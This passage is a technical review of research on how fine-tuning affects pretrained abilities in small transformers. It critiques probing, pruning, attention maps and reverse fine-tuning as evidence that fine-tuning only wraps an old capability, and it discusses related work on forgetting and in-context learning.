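Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used a task much like letter counting to demonstrate the problem. They trained a network to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c*s were irrelevant to the answer, but a probe detected them well above chance. The effect was weaker in networks with smaller internal vectors. They also trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where every sentence was in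 the past tense. Probes recovered tense about as well from these networks as from ones trained on ordinary data. They concluded that a probe's failure can be more meaningful than its success.

Several studies have also altered a model's internal vectors and measured the effect on its output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed particular properties from BERT's vectors and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model that handles both images and text. The direction in its vectors that most influenced its behaviour distinguished two types of task with only 54% accuracy, whereas random directions averaged 82.5%.

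In the closest parallel, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) fine-tuned an image model to report the number of black shapes in a picture, from 1 to 10. To see whether the answer changed, the study copied internal vectors from a picture with two shapes into the processing of a picture with one. In the final layers, probes could decode the total from the vectors at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly there, yet replacing the vectors could change the answer from 1 to 2.

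How damaging this is depends on which claim the probes are meant to support. Under Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability, a readable count of *a*s is enough to show that the capability has survived. The claim that fine-tuning wraps the capability is stronger, because it requires the model to compute its new answer from the old count. A probe alone can't establish that. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a test that can, which is to change the part of the vector that carries the information and see whether behaviour changes with it. In a wrapped counter, raising the internal count of *a*s by two should raise the reported number of *b*s by two. None of the counting experiments does this, although pruning comes fairly close, because it also involves intervening in the network and observing the output.

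### Where the compiled model attends

Attention patterns are often hard to interpret, and Jain and colleagues say only that heavy attention to a token can imply "in a crude sense" that the token matters for the task. The compiled counter's attention is easier to interpret because its second block counts by attending to every *a*, so a new mechanism for counting *b*s should have moved that attention to the *b*s.

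When all the fine-tuning strings had the planted difference, the model continued to attend to *a*s and barely attended to *b*s at learning rates of both 0.001 and 0.01, even though its training had rewarded it only for reporting the number of *b*s. As the researchers lowered the share of strings with the planted difference at the 0.01 rate, attention to *b*s grew. They saw the same patterns on three input strings, which is a small sample, but the compiled mechanism works the same way on every string.

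This is probably the best evidence that the shortcut uses the old count. The pattern appeared without anyone training a classifier or selecting weights to find the old task. It also fits the model's answers. The model got 94.3% of the correlated strings right, even though it hardly attends to *b*s in the block that does the counting and so has no obvious way to count them.

Continued attention to *a*s is much weaker evidence that the old ability survives when the correlation is absent. At the 0.001 rate, the model still attended to *a*s but could no longer do either task reliably, giving the correct number of *a*s for only 25.7% of uncorrelated strings and the correct number of *b*s for 27.2%. At the 0.01 rate, the model attended to both letters and counted *b*s well. The researchers infer that it probably kept the old ability too, because some first-layer MLP neurons still responded to *a*s,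 though in a different channel from before. But the compiled mechanism computes the count from the share of attention left for the start token. If the head attends equally to *a*s and *b*s, that share reflects their total, so the original formula no longer gives the number of *a*s.

### A task where the model ignored the shortcut

The other compiled model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, and fine-tuning trains it to return the letter at another rank. The shortcut is to find the fifth-largest letter and shift it a fixed distance along the alphabet.

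At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ the two compiled models behaved very differently, even though all their fine-tuning strings had the correlation:

| Compiled model | Correct new answers, correlation present | Correct new answers, correlation absent |
|---|---|---|
| Counting *b*s | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Letter at a new rank | 90.2% | 88.6% |

The ranking model found the right letter almost as often when the shortcut failed. Its attention maps suggest why: the ranking in the first block was intact, and only the readout in the third block had changed. (Higher learning rates distorted the ranking itself.)

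Jain and colleagues take this as support for their account, and it does show fine-tuning changing a small part of a computation and leaving the rest intact. But it does not fit their formula g ∘ f_C, which applies a new function to the old answer. Once the correlation is gone, the fifth-largest letter doesn't determine the letter at another rank, so no function of the old answer could have scored 88.6%. The model must have used the ranking, an intermediate result that the program computes before it selects a letter.

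The difference between the tasks probably comes from where the old program holds the information the new task needs. The ranking program already works out every letter's rank, so returning a different letter requires little more than changing the number it compares the ranks with. The counting program labels each letter as *a* or not *a* at the start and counts only the *a*s. To count *b*s it would need a new label in the first block, but adding one to the finished count needs only a small change near the end.

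### Whether the methods support each other

Jain and colleagues argue that consistent results from several tools make their conclusions more robust to the pitfalls of any one. This is reasonable to the extent that the tools fail for different reasons. Pruning and probing are not fully independent, because both use correct answers to the old task to guide the search, but they cover some of each other's weaknesses. A probe may read a count that has no effect on the answer, but pruning shows that the answer itself changes. Probing also finds the count with the whole network in place, which matters because pruning may create an ability by disabling parts of the network.

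The agreeing results also come from different models. The attention maps come from compiled models and the layer-by-layer probes from grammar-trained ones, while pruning and scoring cover both. The best evidence that the shortcut reads the old count therefore comes from a network whose counting mechanism was written by hand. For a network that learned to count through training, the evidence is mainly the pruned neurons and how the probe results change with the correlation.

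Jain and colleagues also tested for the pretrained ability without pruning or probes. They pretrained a grammar model with three task tokens that all meant "count", pairing one with *a*, *b* and *c* and the other two only with *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*s using the first token. Afterwards the model failed to count *a*s when the prompt used that token, but it counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that counting *b*s had been frequent enough in pretraining. The fine-tuned model must therefore still have had the ability to count *a*s. When the researchers did add probes, they could read the number of *a*s around the middle blocks even for prompts with the first token, where the model's answer was wrong.

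## Reverse fine-tuning and what the speed of recovery shows

Jain and colleagues examined their fine-tuned models with pruning, probes and attention maps. They also used reverse fine-tuning, which involves training a fine-tuned model on data from its original pretraining task and measuring how fast the old behaviour returns.

In the counting experiments, the researchers fine-tune a model to count *b*s, then train it to count *a*s again. As with the probes, the test strings lack the planted difference. If the correct answers return within a few steps, the researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter the ability to count *a*s.

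The researchers set the learning rate for reverse fine-tuning lower than in fine-tuning. With enough training at a high rate, almost any model of this kind could learn to count *a*s, whether or not it had been able to before. A low rate makes it harder to learn the ability from scratch, so recovery at that rate is stronger evidence that the model had kept it.

Recovery in a few steps means little without a comparison. The main baseline is a model that learned to count *b*s but not *a*s in pretraining. Jain and colleagues train it to count *a*s and record how long it takes. If the fine-tuned model learns much faster, it must have kept something useful from its earlier practice with *a*s.

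### Why speed might reveal an intact ability

Jain and colleagues cite two papers on cause and effect to connect fast relearning with an unaltered ability. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed finding out which of two variables causes the other by comparing how quickly different models adapt to a change. In one of their examples, a model stores how often it rains and, separately, how likely people are to open umbrellas in each kind of weather. If the weather gets wetter, only the first part has to change. A model that instead stores how often umbrellas are open and how likely rain is when they are would have to change both parts.

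If each variable can take N values, the correctly organised model has to relearn N − 1 numbers and the other model N² − 1, or 9 and 99 when N = 10. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the average gradient is zero for any part that the model had learned correctly and that the change did not affect, so training tends to leave that part unchanged. In their 10,000 simulations with N = 10, the correctly organised model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data both models performed equally well.

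Applied to fine-tuning, the argument is that if the *a*-counter is intact beneath a wrapper, the model has little to relearn, because only the wrapper has to change. If fine-tuning had destroyed the counter, reverse fine-tuning would have to rebuild it. Jain and colleagues say that such results can formalise their inference, but they don't formalise it themselves.

The analogy is imperfect. In the rain example, the data shows both variables and each part of the model has its own parameters, so an error in one part does not affect the other. A transformer's training data contains only the final answer. If a wrapper turns a correct count of *a*s into a wrong answer, the error signal passes back through the wrapper and also changes the counter's weights, even though they were correct.

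There is also a problem with counting parameters. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, call the reasoning appealing but "not rigorous", because the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They argue that the distance the parameters have to travel matters more. For one class of simple models, they use the bound

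> expected error after T steps ≤ (‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / c + cB²) / (2√T)

Here θ₀ is the vector of starting parameters, and θ* is the nearest set of parameters that fits the new data as well as possible. B is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, and c sets the learning rate. The first term is four times as large for a model that starts twice as far from θ*.

Distance and parameter count often agree. When the cause changes, as with wetter weather, Le Priol and colleagues prove that the squared distance is at least K times greater for the wrongly organised model, where K is the number of values each variable can take. But when the effect changes, the wrongly organised model can start closer to a solution. In simulations of this case with K = 20 and data generated by Bengio and colleagues' method, it adapted faster on average. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*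 (2022) compared a wider range of models and found that those with separate modules adapted considerably faster than undivided ones. The causal model was only slightly faster than the other modular models, so fast adaptation was a poor guide to whether a model had the right causal structure.

According to Le Priol and colleagues, fast relearning suggests that the fine-tuned weights are close to weights that perform the old task. They could be close because the ability is intact under a small wrapper, but also because the ability is broken and needs only a small repair. Suppose someone sets to zero the few weights that detect the letter *a* in the compiled counter. No later layer would then hold the count, so by Jain and colleagues' definition the capability would be gone. Training might still restore it quickly, because only a few weights would need to change. So reverse fine-tuning can't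 replace probes as a test of whether the count is still there.

Low learning rates add to the difficulty. They keep the weights near their pretrained values, so some speed of recovery is to be expected whatever has happened to the mechanism. (The bound also assumes a loss with a simple bowl shape, which transformers don't have.)

### Relearning to count

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned grammar-trained models for 10,000 steps to count *b*s and then retrained them to count *a*s. They report roughly these recovery times:

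| Model before retraining | Steps needed to count *a*s |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a strongly relevant ability from pretraining (high or medium prior) | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned, with only a weakly relevant ability (low prior) | About 3,000 |
| Baseline that had never learned to count *a*s | 4,500, at the medium rate only |

Before fine-tuning, the models in the first row could already count *b*s well. Jain and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly amplified this ability and did little harm to the models' ability to count *a*s. The recovery times support this, since the models needed between a forty-fifth and about a fifth of the baseline's steps.

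Some of these models had little to recover. In the appendix, Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned the models for a fuller version of this experiment at the large learning rate of 10⁻⁴. In their accuracy tables, a medium-prior model fine-tuned at that rate without the planted difference still counted *a*s correctly on 92.6% of uncorrelated strings. When every fine-tuning string had the difference, accuracy fell to 15.9% with the medium prior and 19% with the high prior. The researchers report quick recovery in these more informative cases too.

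The step counts may overstate how much training these models needed. Fine-tuning began with a 2,000-step learning-rate warm-up. If the researchers kept that schedule for retraining, the learning rate at step 100 was only a twentieth of its maximum.

The gap in the low-prior case is much smaller. A model that had counted *a*s perfectly after pretraining needed about two thirds as many steps as one that had never done so. If the old ability had survived intact and only a handful of neurons hid it, it should have come back much sooner. The researchers also describe the two results slightly differently, saying that strongly relevant models "start to perform well" but that the baseline reaches perfect accuracy. A difference of 1,500 steps is weak evidence for a conclusion.

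The fine-tuned models' advantage is clearer when learning rates are compared. They recovered even at the small rate of 10⁻⁶, whereas the baseline reached perfect accuracy only at the medium rate of 10⁻⁵.

Low-prior models needed thousands of steps to recover the old count, although pruning 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring it back, probably because the two experiments used different learning rates for fine-tuning. The pruned models were fine-tuned at the small rate, while the models in the fuller retraining experiment were fine-tuned at a rate 100 times higher. At the higher rate, probes also recovered the number of *a*s less accurately, especially in low-prior models. The 3,000 steps may well reflect a partly damaged ability, so they are a bad estimate of how long recovery would take after fine-tuning at the small rate.

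Low-prior models recovered sooner if their fine-tuning strings had contained the planted difference, which fits the wrapper account particularly well. This also matches the probe results, in which fine-tuning preserved the old count better when the shortcut depended on it. The planted difference mattered less in models with a strongly relevant ability. Jain and colleagues saw revival after every length of pretraining they tried, from 10,000 to 200,000 steps.

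The researchers repeated the comparison with compiled models. After fine-tuning at 10⁻², a compiled *a*-counter recovered with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁴, and its attention returned to the *a*s. It did not recover after fine-tuning at 10⁻¹. The baseline learned to count *a*s only at 10⁻², and needed more steps. Around step 1,000, the fine-tuned model did worse at 10⁻² than at 10⁻³. The researchers' explanation is that such large updates forced something like retraining. If so, the smaller updates worked better because they disturbed less of what was already there.

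### Training the model to give wrong answers

In these experiments, fine-tuning teaches a new task, and any loss of the old one is a side effect. Safety training, however, aims to stop a model from doing something, so Jain and colleagues tried to remove the old ability directly. They kept the prompts that ask for the number of *a*s but trained the model to answer them incorrectly, for example with the number of *b*s.

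They then retrained the model trained on wrong answers to give the right ones, and compared it with three others: one that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline that had only counted *b*s, and one that started from random weights. They concentrated on the low prior, where recovery had taken longest. The model trained on wrong answers recovered about as efficiently as the one with ordinary fine-tuning, and more efficiently than the two that had never counted *a*s.

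The number of *a*s could also still be decoded with probes in most settings. Probe accuracy dropped only for low-prior models fine-tuned at the medium rate, as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Training directly against the old answers therefore seems to have removed no more of the ability than training on something else.

This is a fairly mild form of removal, however. A model can satisfy it by reporting its count of *b*s when asked for *a*s. If every string has the planted difference, it can instead keep counting *a*s and add one. In neither case does training push the network to stop computing the old count, because the loss depends only on the answer. The experiment shows that penalising correct answers does not by itself remove the computation behind them. It doesn't show what would happen if training also penalised the internal count.

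### Removing plot twists from stories

To test whether the pattern also appears in ordinary English, Jain and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the version they chose, each story follows an instruction that contains a summary, a sentence and three words to include, and up to three features, such as dialogue, foreshadowing, a bad ending or a twist. In one sample, which lists dialogue and a twist, a sudden wind blows an elderly engine called Eddie off the tracks.

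The researchers trained models with 91 million parameters, about 30 times as many as the counting models, for 30,000 steps. The models have 12 layers and a design similar to Llama 2. They could write coherent stories of several paragraphs that followed such instructions. The researchers then tried to stop them from writing twists, in three ways:

- Filtering removes every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data.
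- Filtering with randomisation also adds the instruction "Twist" to stories that have none, so the model learns to ignore it.
- Filtering with mix and match replaces the instruction "Foreshadowing" with "Twist", so a request for a twist leads to a story with foreshadowing.

They then retrained each model on stories that all contained twists. As a control, they pretrained another model on data without twist stories and gave it the same training on twists. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to recognise twists, which it did with 92% accuracy, and used it to judge the stories that the models wrote when asked for a twist. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist after different amounts of retraining.

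| Fine-tuning method and learning rate | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, medium | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Randomisation, medium | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Mix and match, medium | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Filtering, small | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Randomisation, small | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Mix and match, small | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

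Jain and colleagues conclude that every fine-tuned model relearned twists more efficiently than the control. After 30 steps, the six models averaged 73%, against 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

The first column shows that before any retraining, the two models with filtering alone still wrote twists in 44% and 69% of their stories, and the mix-and-match models did so in 31% and 50%. Only the randomisation models had fallen to the level of the control. Yet Jain and colleagues write in their appendix that most of the methods removed the ability from the models' behaviour, with scores dropping close to zero. They don't explain the discrepancy.

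The high scores for filtering are unsurprising, because that method only removes examples of twists. It never shows the model a request for a twist followed by something else, so the model has little reason to change its response. Mix and match does teach a different response, though the classifier may have counted some foreshadowing as a twist. Whatever the cause, a model that writes twists in 69% of its stories has not even appeared to lose the ability, so its score of 88% after 30 steps is weak evidence about recovery.

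The figures are also very noisy. The mix-and-match model at the medium rate went from 31% to 88%, then down to 50% and up to 75%. Every percentage in the table except the single 82% is a rounded multiple of 1/16, which suggests that each comes from just 16 stories. If so, chance accounts for many of the swings, but it is very unlikely to produce 11 twists in 16 stories when the true rate is near zero.

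The fairest comparison is between the randomisation models and the control, because they all started at 12%. (Some of that 12% is probably classifier error, as the control had never seen a story labelled as having a twist.) After 30 steps, the randomisation models had reached 44% and 56%, against 31% for the control. If there were 16 stories in each group, that is seven and nine twists against five, which is weak evidence. After 300 steps, they had reached 69% and 81%, against 44%. This gap is clearer and is in the direction the wrapper account predicts, but the sample is still small.

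The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, since it measures the model's prediction of every token and doesn't depend on a classifier. During retraining, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps and settled at a level the control never reached. The models evidently kept something from their pretraining on twist stories that the control could not acquire in the same amount of retraining.

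Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from a model's internal vectors, averaged over the last ten tokens, whether a story contained a twist. They compared each fine-tuned model with two others, one pretrained with twist stories and one without. The model pretrained without twists served as a baseline, which the counting probes lacked. At the small learning rate, no method removed a meaningful amount of information about twists. At the medium rate, the models lost somewhat more. For other features, such as foreshadowing and bad endings, the differences between all the models were negligible, so the difference for twists seems to come specifically from training on twists.

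These probes test whether a model can recognise a twist. Jain and colleagues consider recognition a necessary part of modelling such stories, which is plausible, but a model might still notice a twist in a finished story after losing the ability to write one. The evidence that the model can still write twists comes from the retraining.

### Related features and the ability itself

A fine-tuned model could relearn a task quickly even if it had lost the ability to do it, as long as it had kept other skills that help. To count *a*s, a model has to parse the prompt, use only the last 40 letters, add up the matches and output the total as a single token. It can learn all of these skills from counting *b*s.

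The baseline addresses much of this concern because it had also learned to count *b*s, so general counting skills can't explain why it was slower. The model trained from random weights is a weaker control, since it shows only that the task takes a while to learn from scratch. In the story experiment, the control model could write fluent stories with dialogue and foreshadowing and lacked only experience with twists, so poorer English can't explain its slower progress.

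The controls don't rule out help from features that concern *a*s but don't count them. Most of the other pretraining tasks also involved *a*s, and the low-prior models were trained on those tasks almost exclusively with that letter. Jain and colleagues describe the baseline as a model pretrained to count *b*s, so it presumably had little or no training with *a*s on any task. The low-prior models' ability to find *a*s could therefore explain some of the 1,500-step gap between them and the baseline. A model pretrained on every task involving *a*s except counting them would have been a more exact control.

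This doubt applies less to the compiled models. Their program only counts *a*s, so any head start must come from that program or what fine-tuning left of it. Fast recovery still can't show whether the whole program survived, because repairing a damaged counter might also be faster than learning one from scratch.

It is also debatable how far one can separate an ability from the features that support it. Counting *a*s consists mostly of finding them. If fine-tuning preserved the part that finds them and destroyed the part that adds them up, the capability would be gone by Jain and colleagues' definition, but little would need to be retrained to restore it. For a developer worried about misuse, the time to recovery may matter more than whether a probe can find the complete answer. By that standard, even the control offers limited reassurance. Its pretraining data contained no twist stories,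 yet after 3,000 steps it wrote twists in 81% of its stories.

### From retraining on the old task to unrelated fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues use these results to warn that unrelated fine-tuning could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the work, describes the finding behind this warning more narrowly, saying that a wrapped capability revives with further training on a task where it is relevant.

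The retraining experiments are narrower still. The researchers retrained the counting models on the original task of counting *a*s, and the story models on stories that all contained twists, so every training example rewarded the behaviour they were trying to recover. This is a good model of someone who wants a suppressed ability back and has examples of it, but a poor model of a customer who fine-tunes a chatbot on, say, customer service transcripts and has no interest in what its safety training suppressed.

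The warning is therefore an inference. It could be correct if a wrapper is so fragile that almost any further training disrupts it, or if the unrelated task uses the same underlying ability. But a small wrapper could also survive unrelated training, because the new data would not penalize it. The researchers could have tested this in the same small models, for example by fine-tuning a wrapped *a*-counter to locate *a*s, or to read the letter at a given position, and then checking whether it had started to count *a*s again. Studies of safety loss after ordinary fine-tuning of large models test the warning more directly.

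## When fine-tuning damages or adds an ability instead of wrapping it

Wrappers tend to form when fine-tuning takes small steps and a slight adjustment to an old ability gives the right answers. Under other conditions, fine-tuning can break the old mechanism or build a new one. This is clearest in the compiled models, because their source code specifies the mechanism that fine-tuning starts from.

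### Learning rates that break the old mechanism

Retraining restored the compiled model's ability to count *a*s after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1. Jain and colleagues conclude that the higher rate had damaged the original ability, but their evidence that retraining failed is attention maps for three strings, without accuracy figures.

The high learning rate also taught the new task better. With no planted difference in the fine-tuning strings, the model counted *b*s with 100% accuracy at a rate of 0.1 but mostly failed at 0.001. When 90% of the strings had one more *b* than *a*, the model fine-tuned at 0.1 was still right on every test string without that difference, while the one fine-tuned at 0.01 was right on 39.3%. But when all the fine-tuning strings had the difference, the model still attended to *a*s even at 0.1, and it got only 0.7% of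 the test strings without the difference right. So the old mechanism can survive a high learning rate if using it helps the model fit the fine-tuning data.

Recovery after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 was less consistent than the attention maps suggest. The accuracy table appears to give scores early and late in retraining. If so, models retrained at 0.0001 ended up counting *a*s correctly on over 96% of uncorrelated strings when all or none of their fine-tuning strings had the planted difference, but on only 26% to 28% when 20% to 60% of them had it. Jain and colleagues don't discuss this gap. Mixed data may have left the network with parts of both methods, and the steps in retraining may have been too small to separate them.

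The model that finds the fifth-largest letter was easier to damage, since only the lowest rate left its ranking of the letters intact. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model returned the letter at the new rank, on strings without the planted correlation.

| Learning rate | No correlation in fine-tuning | Full correlation in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.01 | 52.6% | 14.4% |
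| 0.001 | 28.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.0001 | 91.1% | 88.6% |

Jain and colleagues say that distorting the ranking led to poor performance on the new task. This fits the results at the two middle learning rates, but at the highest rate, 0.1, the model scored 99.3% with a distorted ranking, so it had presumably learned another way to do the task. The model also did well at the lowest rate, where it reused the old mechanism. A rate of 0.001 was low enough to keep the counter attending to *a*s but too high to preserve the ranking, so the highest safe learning rate depends on the mechanism.

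These experiments also leave open why low learning rates preserve abilities. Every model was fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, so a lower rate usually meant the model learned less. A grammar-trained model with a low prior, fine-tuned without the planted difference, could count *b*s in 99.8% of uncorrelated strings at a rate of 10⁻⁵ but only 51.8% at 10⁻⁶. Low rates may preserve an old ability only because the model hasn't yet learned much of the new one.

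Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to the same level of performance. They pretrained transformers with 6 million parameters on English to a fixed loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to a fixed loss at various learning rates. Lower fine-tuning rates still reduced forgetting, which the paper defines as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. Higher pretraining rates reduced it too. But the benefit of lowering the fine-tuning rate levelled off, and beyond that point halving the rate just doubled the number of steps.

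### Room for new knowledge

A wrapper leaves the old ability in place, so the network needs room for both that ability and what fine-tuning adds. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By those estimates, a model with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. If pretraining has nearly filled that capacity, the model can only learn something new by overwriting what it has already stored.

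They tested this with two models of that size. One had seen 20 tokens per parameter in pretraining, or about 120 million tokens, and the other had seen 17,000 per parameter, or about 100 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the loss

> L_total = L_downstream + λ L_replay

L_downstream is the ordinary loss on the Spanish text. L_replay is a penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's, measured on text the original model generated. A larger λ gives more weight to preserving the original predictions.

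The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could only improve at Spanish by getting worse at English, and λ determined the trade-off. In a wider set of runs, every model reached the target loss on Spanish under a weak penalty, though with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models hadn't reached it after 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

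A model that predicts English worse after fine-tuning may still have its old ability, hidden by a wrapper. The penalty makes that less likely here, because it discouraged the model from changing its English predictions while it learned Spanish, and a model with enough capacity should have managed both. Small models pretrained to convergence on mixtures of the two languages also couldn't reach a low loss on both, which suggests that the order of training was not the problem. However, Marek and colleagues didn't look for hidden English knowledge inside the models, and they inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss without measuring how much information the models stored.

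A model can also forget earlier tasks when it has enough capacity to keep them. The researchers trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated, it kept all four abilities. The network evidently had room for all four, so a lack of capacity can't explain the collapse. The old abilities may have survived under wrappers, but the experiment didn't test for that.

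With about 3 million parameters for five simple tasks, the letter-counting models probably had spare capacity too. Spare capacity favours wrapping, so the results may not hold for a small model that has learned nearly as much as it can. Jain and colleagues also mixed old examples into the fine-tuning data, at shares of 0.1%, 10% and 50%. In models with a low prior, performance on the old task fell further when this share was low.

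### Which weights change

Training fewer parameters does not necessarily protect old abilities. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The model learned less and forgot more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

Which part of the computation changes can matter more. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) proves this for a simplified transformer. In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from a few-shot prompt, which contains solved examples, without any change to the weights. Developers often fine-tune a model to do a task zero-shot, meaning without examples in the prompt, because shorter prompts take less compute to process.

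In their setting, each prompt has *n* examples (x_i, y_i), with y_i = θᵀx_i plus noise, followed by a new input x. The list of numbers θ defines the task and varies between prompts in pretraining. The model has one layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step. It represents each example as a column z_i = (1, x_i, y_i) and the new input as z = (1, x, 0), with a zero where the answer belongs. Its prediction is

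> ŷ = vᵀ M Q z

M is the average of z_j z_jᵀ over all *n* + 1 columns, v is the bottom row of the value matrix, and Q combines the query and key matrices. Only two parts of Q matter here, a number q that acts on the constant 1 and a block Q_x that acts on x. For simplicity, suppose the entries of x are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Pretraining on long prompts makes Q_x the identity matrix, sets q to zero, and leaves only the entry of v that applies to the answers. The prediction is then the average of y_j(x_jᵀx), so the model weights each example's answer by how similar its input is to x. This average approaches the correct answer, θᵀx, as the number of examples grows, but the model always predicts 0 when the prompt has no examples.

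Now fine-tune the model to do one task, θ₀, without examples. If v_x is the part of v that reads the input, the zero-shot prediction is

> ŷ = (v_xᵀx)(q + xᵀQ_x x)

The correct answer is θ₀ᵀx, so the second factor has to be the same for every x. But when Q_x is the identity, that factor contains the squared length of x, which varies, so fine-tuning can reach the minimum error only by cancelling the Q_x term. Lee and colleagues' solution is v_x = wθ₀, q = 1/w and Q_x = 0, for any positive w.

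Q_x compares the new input with the examples. Once it is zero, adding examples to the prompt only shrinks the stored answer to θ₀ᵀx/(*n* + 1), plus terms that average out to zero. With many examples, the prediction approaches 0 even on θ₀, the task the model was fine-tuned for.

If fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, Q_x stays as it was. The zero-shot prediction becomes (v_xᵀx)‖x‖², and the best choice of v_x is θ₀/(*d* + 4), where *d* is the number of entries in x. This follows from two averages: xxᵀ‖x‖² averages (*d* + 2) times the identity, and xxᵀ‖x‖⁴ averages (*d* + 2)(*d* + 4) times the identity. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(*d* + 4). With many examples, and with the weight on their answers kept at 1, the prediction approaches

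> θᵀx + θ₀ᵀx / (*d* + 4)

The old ability remains, with a small bias towards θ₀. The next table shows the error above the unavoidable noise for *d* = 5 and a θ₀ of length 1, calculated from Lee and colleagues' formulas. The few-shot columns show the error with unlimited examples.

| What fine-tuning changes | Zero-shot, θ₀ | Few-shot, θ₀ | Few-shot, opposite task −θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained model) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
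| All parameters | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix, also training on few-shot prompts for θ₀ | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

Updating all parameters deletes the few-shot ability by Jain and colleagues' definition too. The final vector contains only x and a single number from the attention layer, and that number no longer reflects how x relates to the examples, so no linear readout could recover θᵀx for a new θ. Updating only the value matrix is much closer to wrapping, because it adds a small term to a computation that still works.

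The proof describes the end point of training, and fine-tuning with few or small steps may stop well before it. However, when Lee and colleagues trained linear attention models with 20 examples per prompt, the models' errors matched the predictions. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. Fine-tuning all its parameters on zero-shot humanities questions lowered its few-shot accuracy, while updating only the value matrices preserved few-shot accuracy and gave similar zero-shot accuracy.

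### An ability that pretraining did not supply

Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability that it did not show after pretraining. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) study prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon". To continue with "Greece", a model has to recall where the Parthenon is and infer from the examples that the answer should be a country rather than, say, a date of construction.

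Their artificial version has 256 subjects with eight types of attribute each. Each pretraining sequence describes one subject by giving the subject, then 80 filler tokens, then one of its attributes, and repeating this with other attributes. A random process generates the filler, with different statistics for each type of attribute, so the filler indicates which type comes next, much as "is located in" would in English. A two-layer transformer learned to complete these sequences well. But when the researchers gave it a list of subjects and attributes without filler, its accuracy was close to zero.

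They then fine-tuned the model on such lists using only half the subjects. It learned to complete lists ending with a subject from the other half. It also learned this when the fine-tuning sequences had one to five filler tokens before each attribute, even though the test lists had none. That filler was too short to identify the type reliably, so the model had to infer the type from the examples.

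The facts about the held-out subjects must have come from pretraining. Fine-tuning added a way to work out which fact the prompt calls for. After fine-tuning, internal vectors for lists with the same type of attribute clustered together, and more tightly as the number of examples grew. When the researchers replaced part of one type's vector with another's, the model's predictions shifted towards the second type, so the model uses this information.

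Vasudeva and colleagues derive a construction for a simpler model with a single attention layer. One attention head finds the subject and rules out every attribute that belongs to other subjects. Another finds the token that names the attribute type and promotes all attributes of that type, so that together the two heads select the right attribute. For lists, the subject head can keep its stored facts, but the other head has to get the type from the attributes in the examples. Under certain assumptions about the data, one or two gradient steps on each of the relevant matrices are enough to make this change. The trained model's heads behaved much as the construction predicts.

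Fine-tuning added a part that determines the attribute type and supplies it as an input to the old capability. This isn't a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' sense, because the new part comes before the old capability instead of after it. Fine-tuning preserved the stored facts and allowed a wider range of prompts to retrieve them.

### When stored facts stay out of reach

Fine-tuning doesn't always teach a model to answer questions about facts it memorized in pretraining. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the rest. When pretraining had included only one version of each biography, the models could reproduce the biographies but mostly failed to answer questions about the held-out people. They could answer these questions when pretraining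 had included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order.

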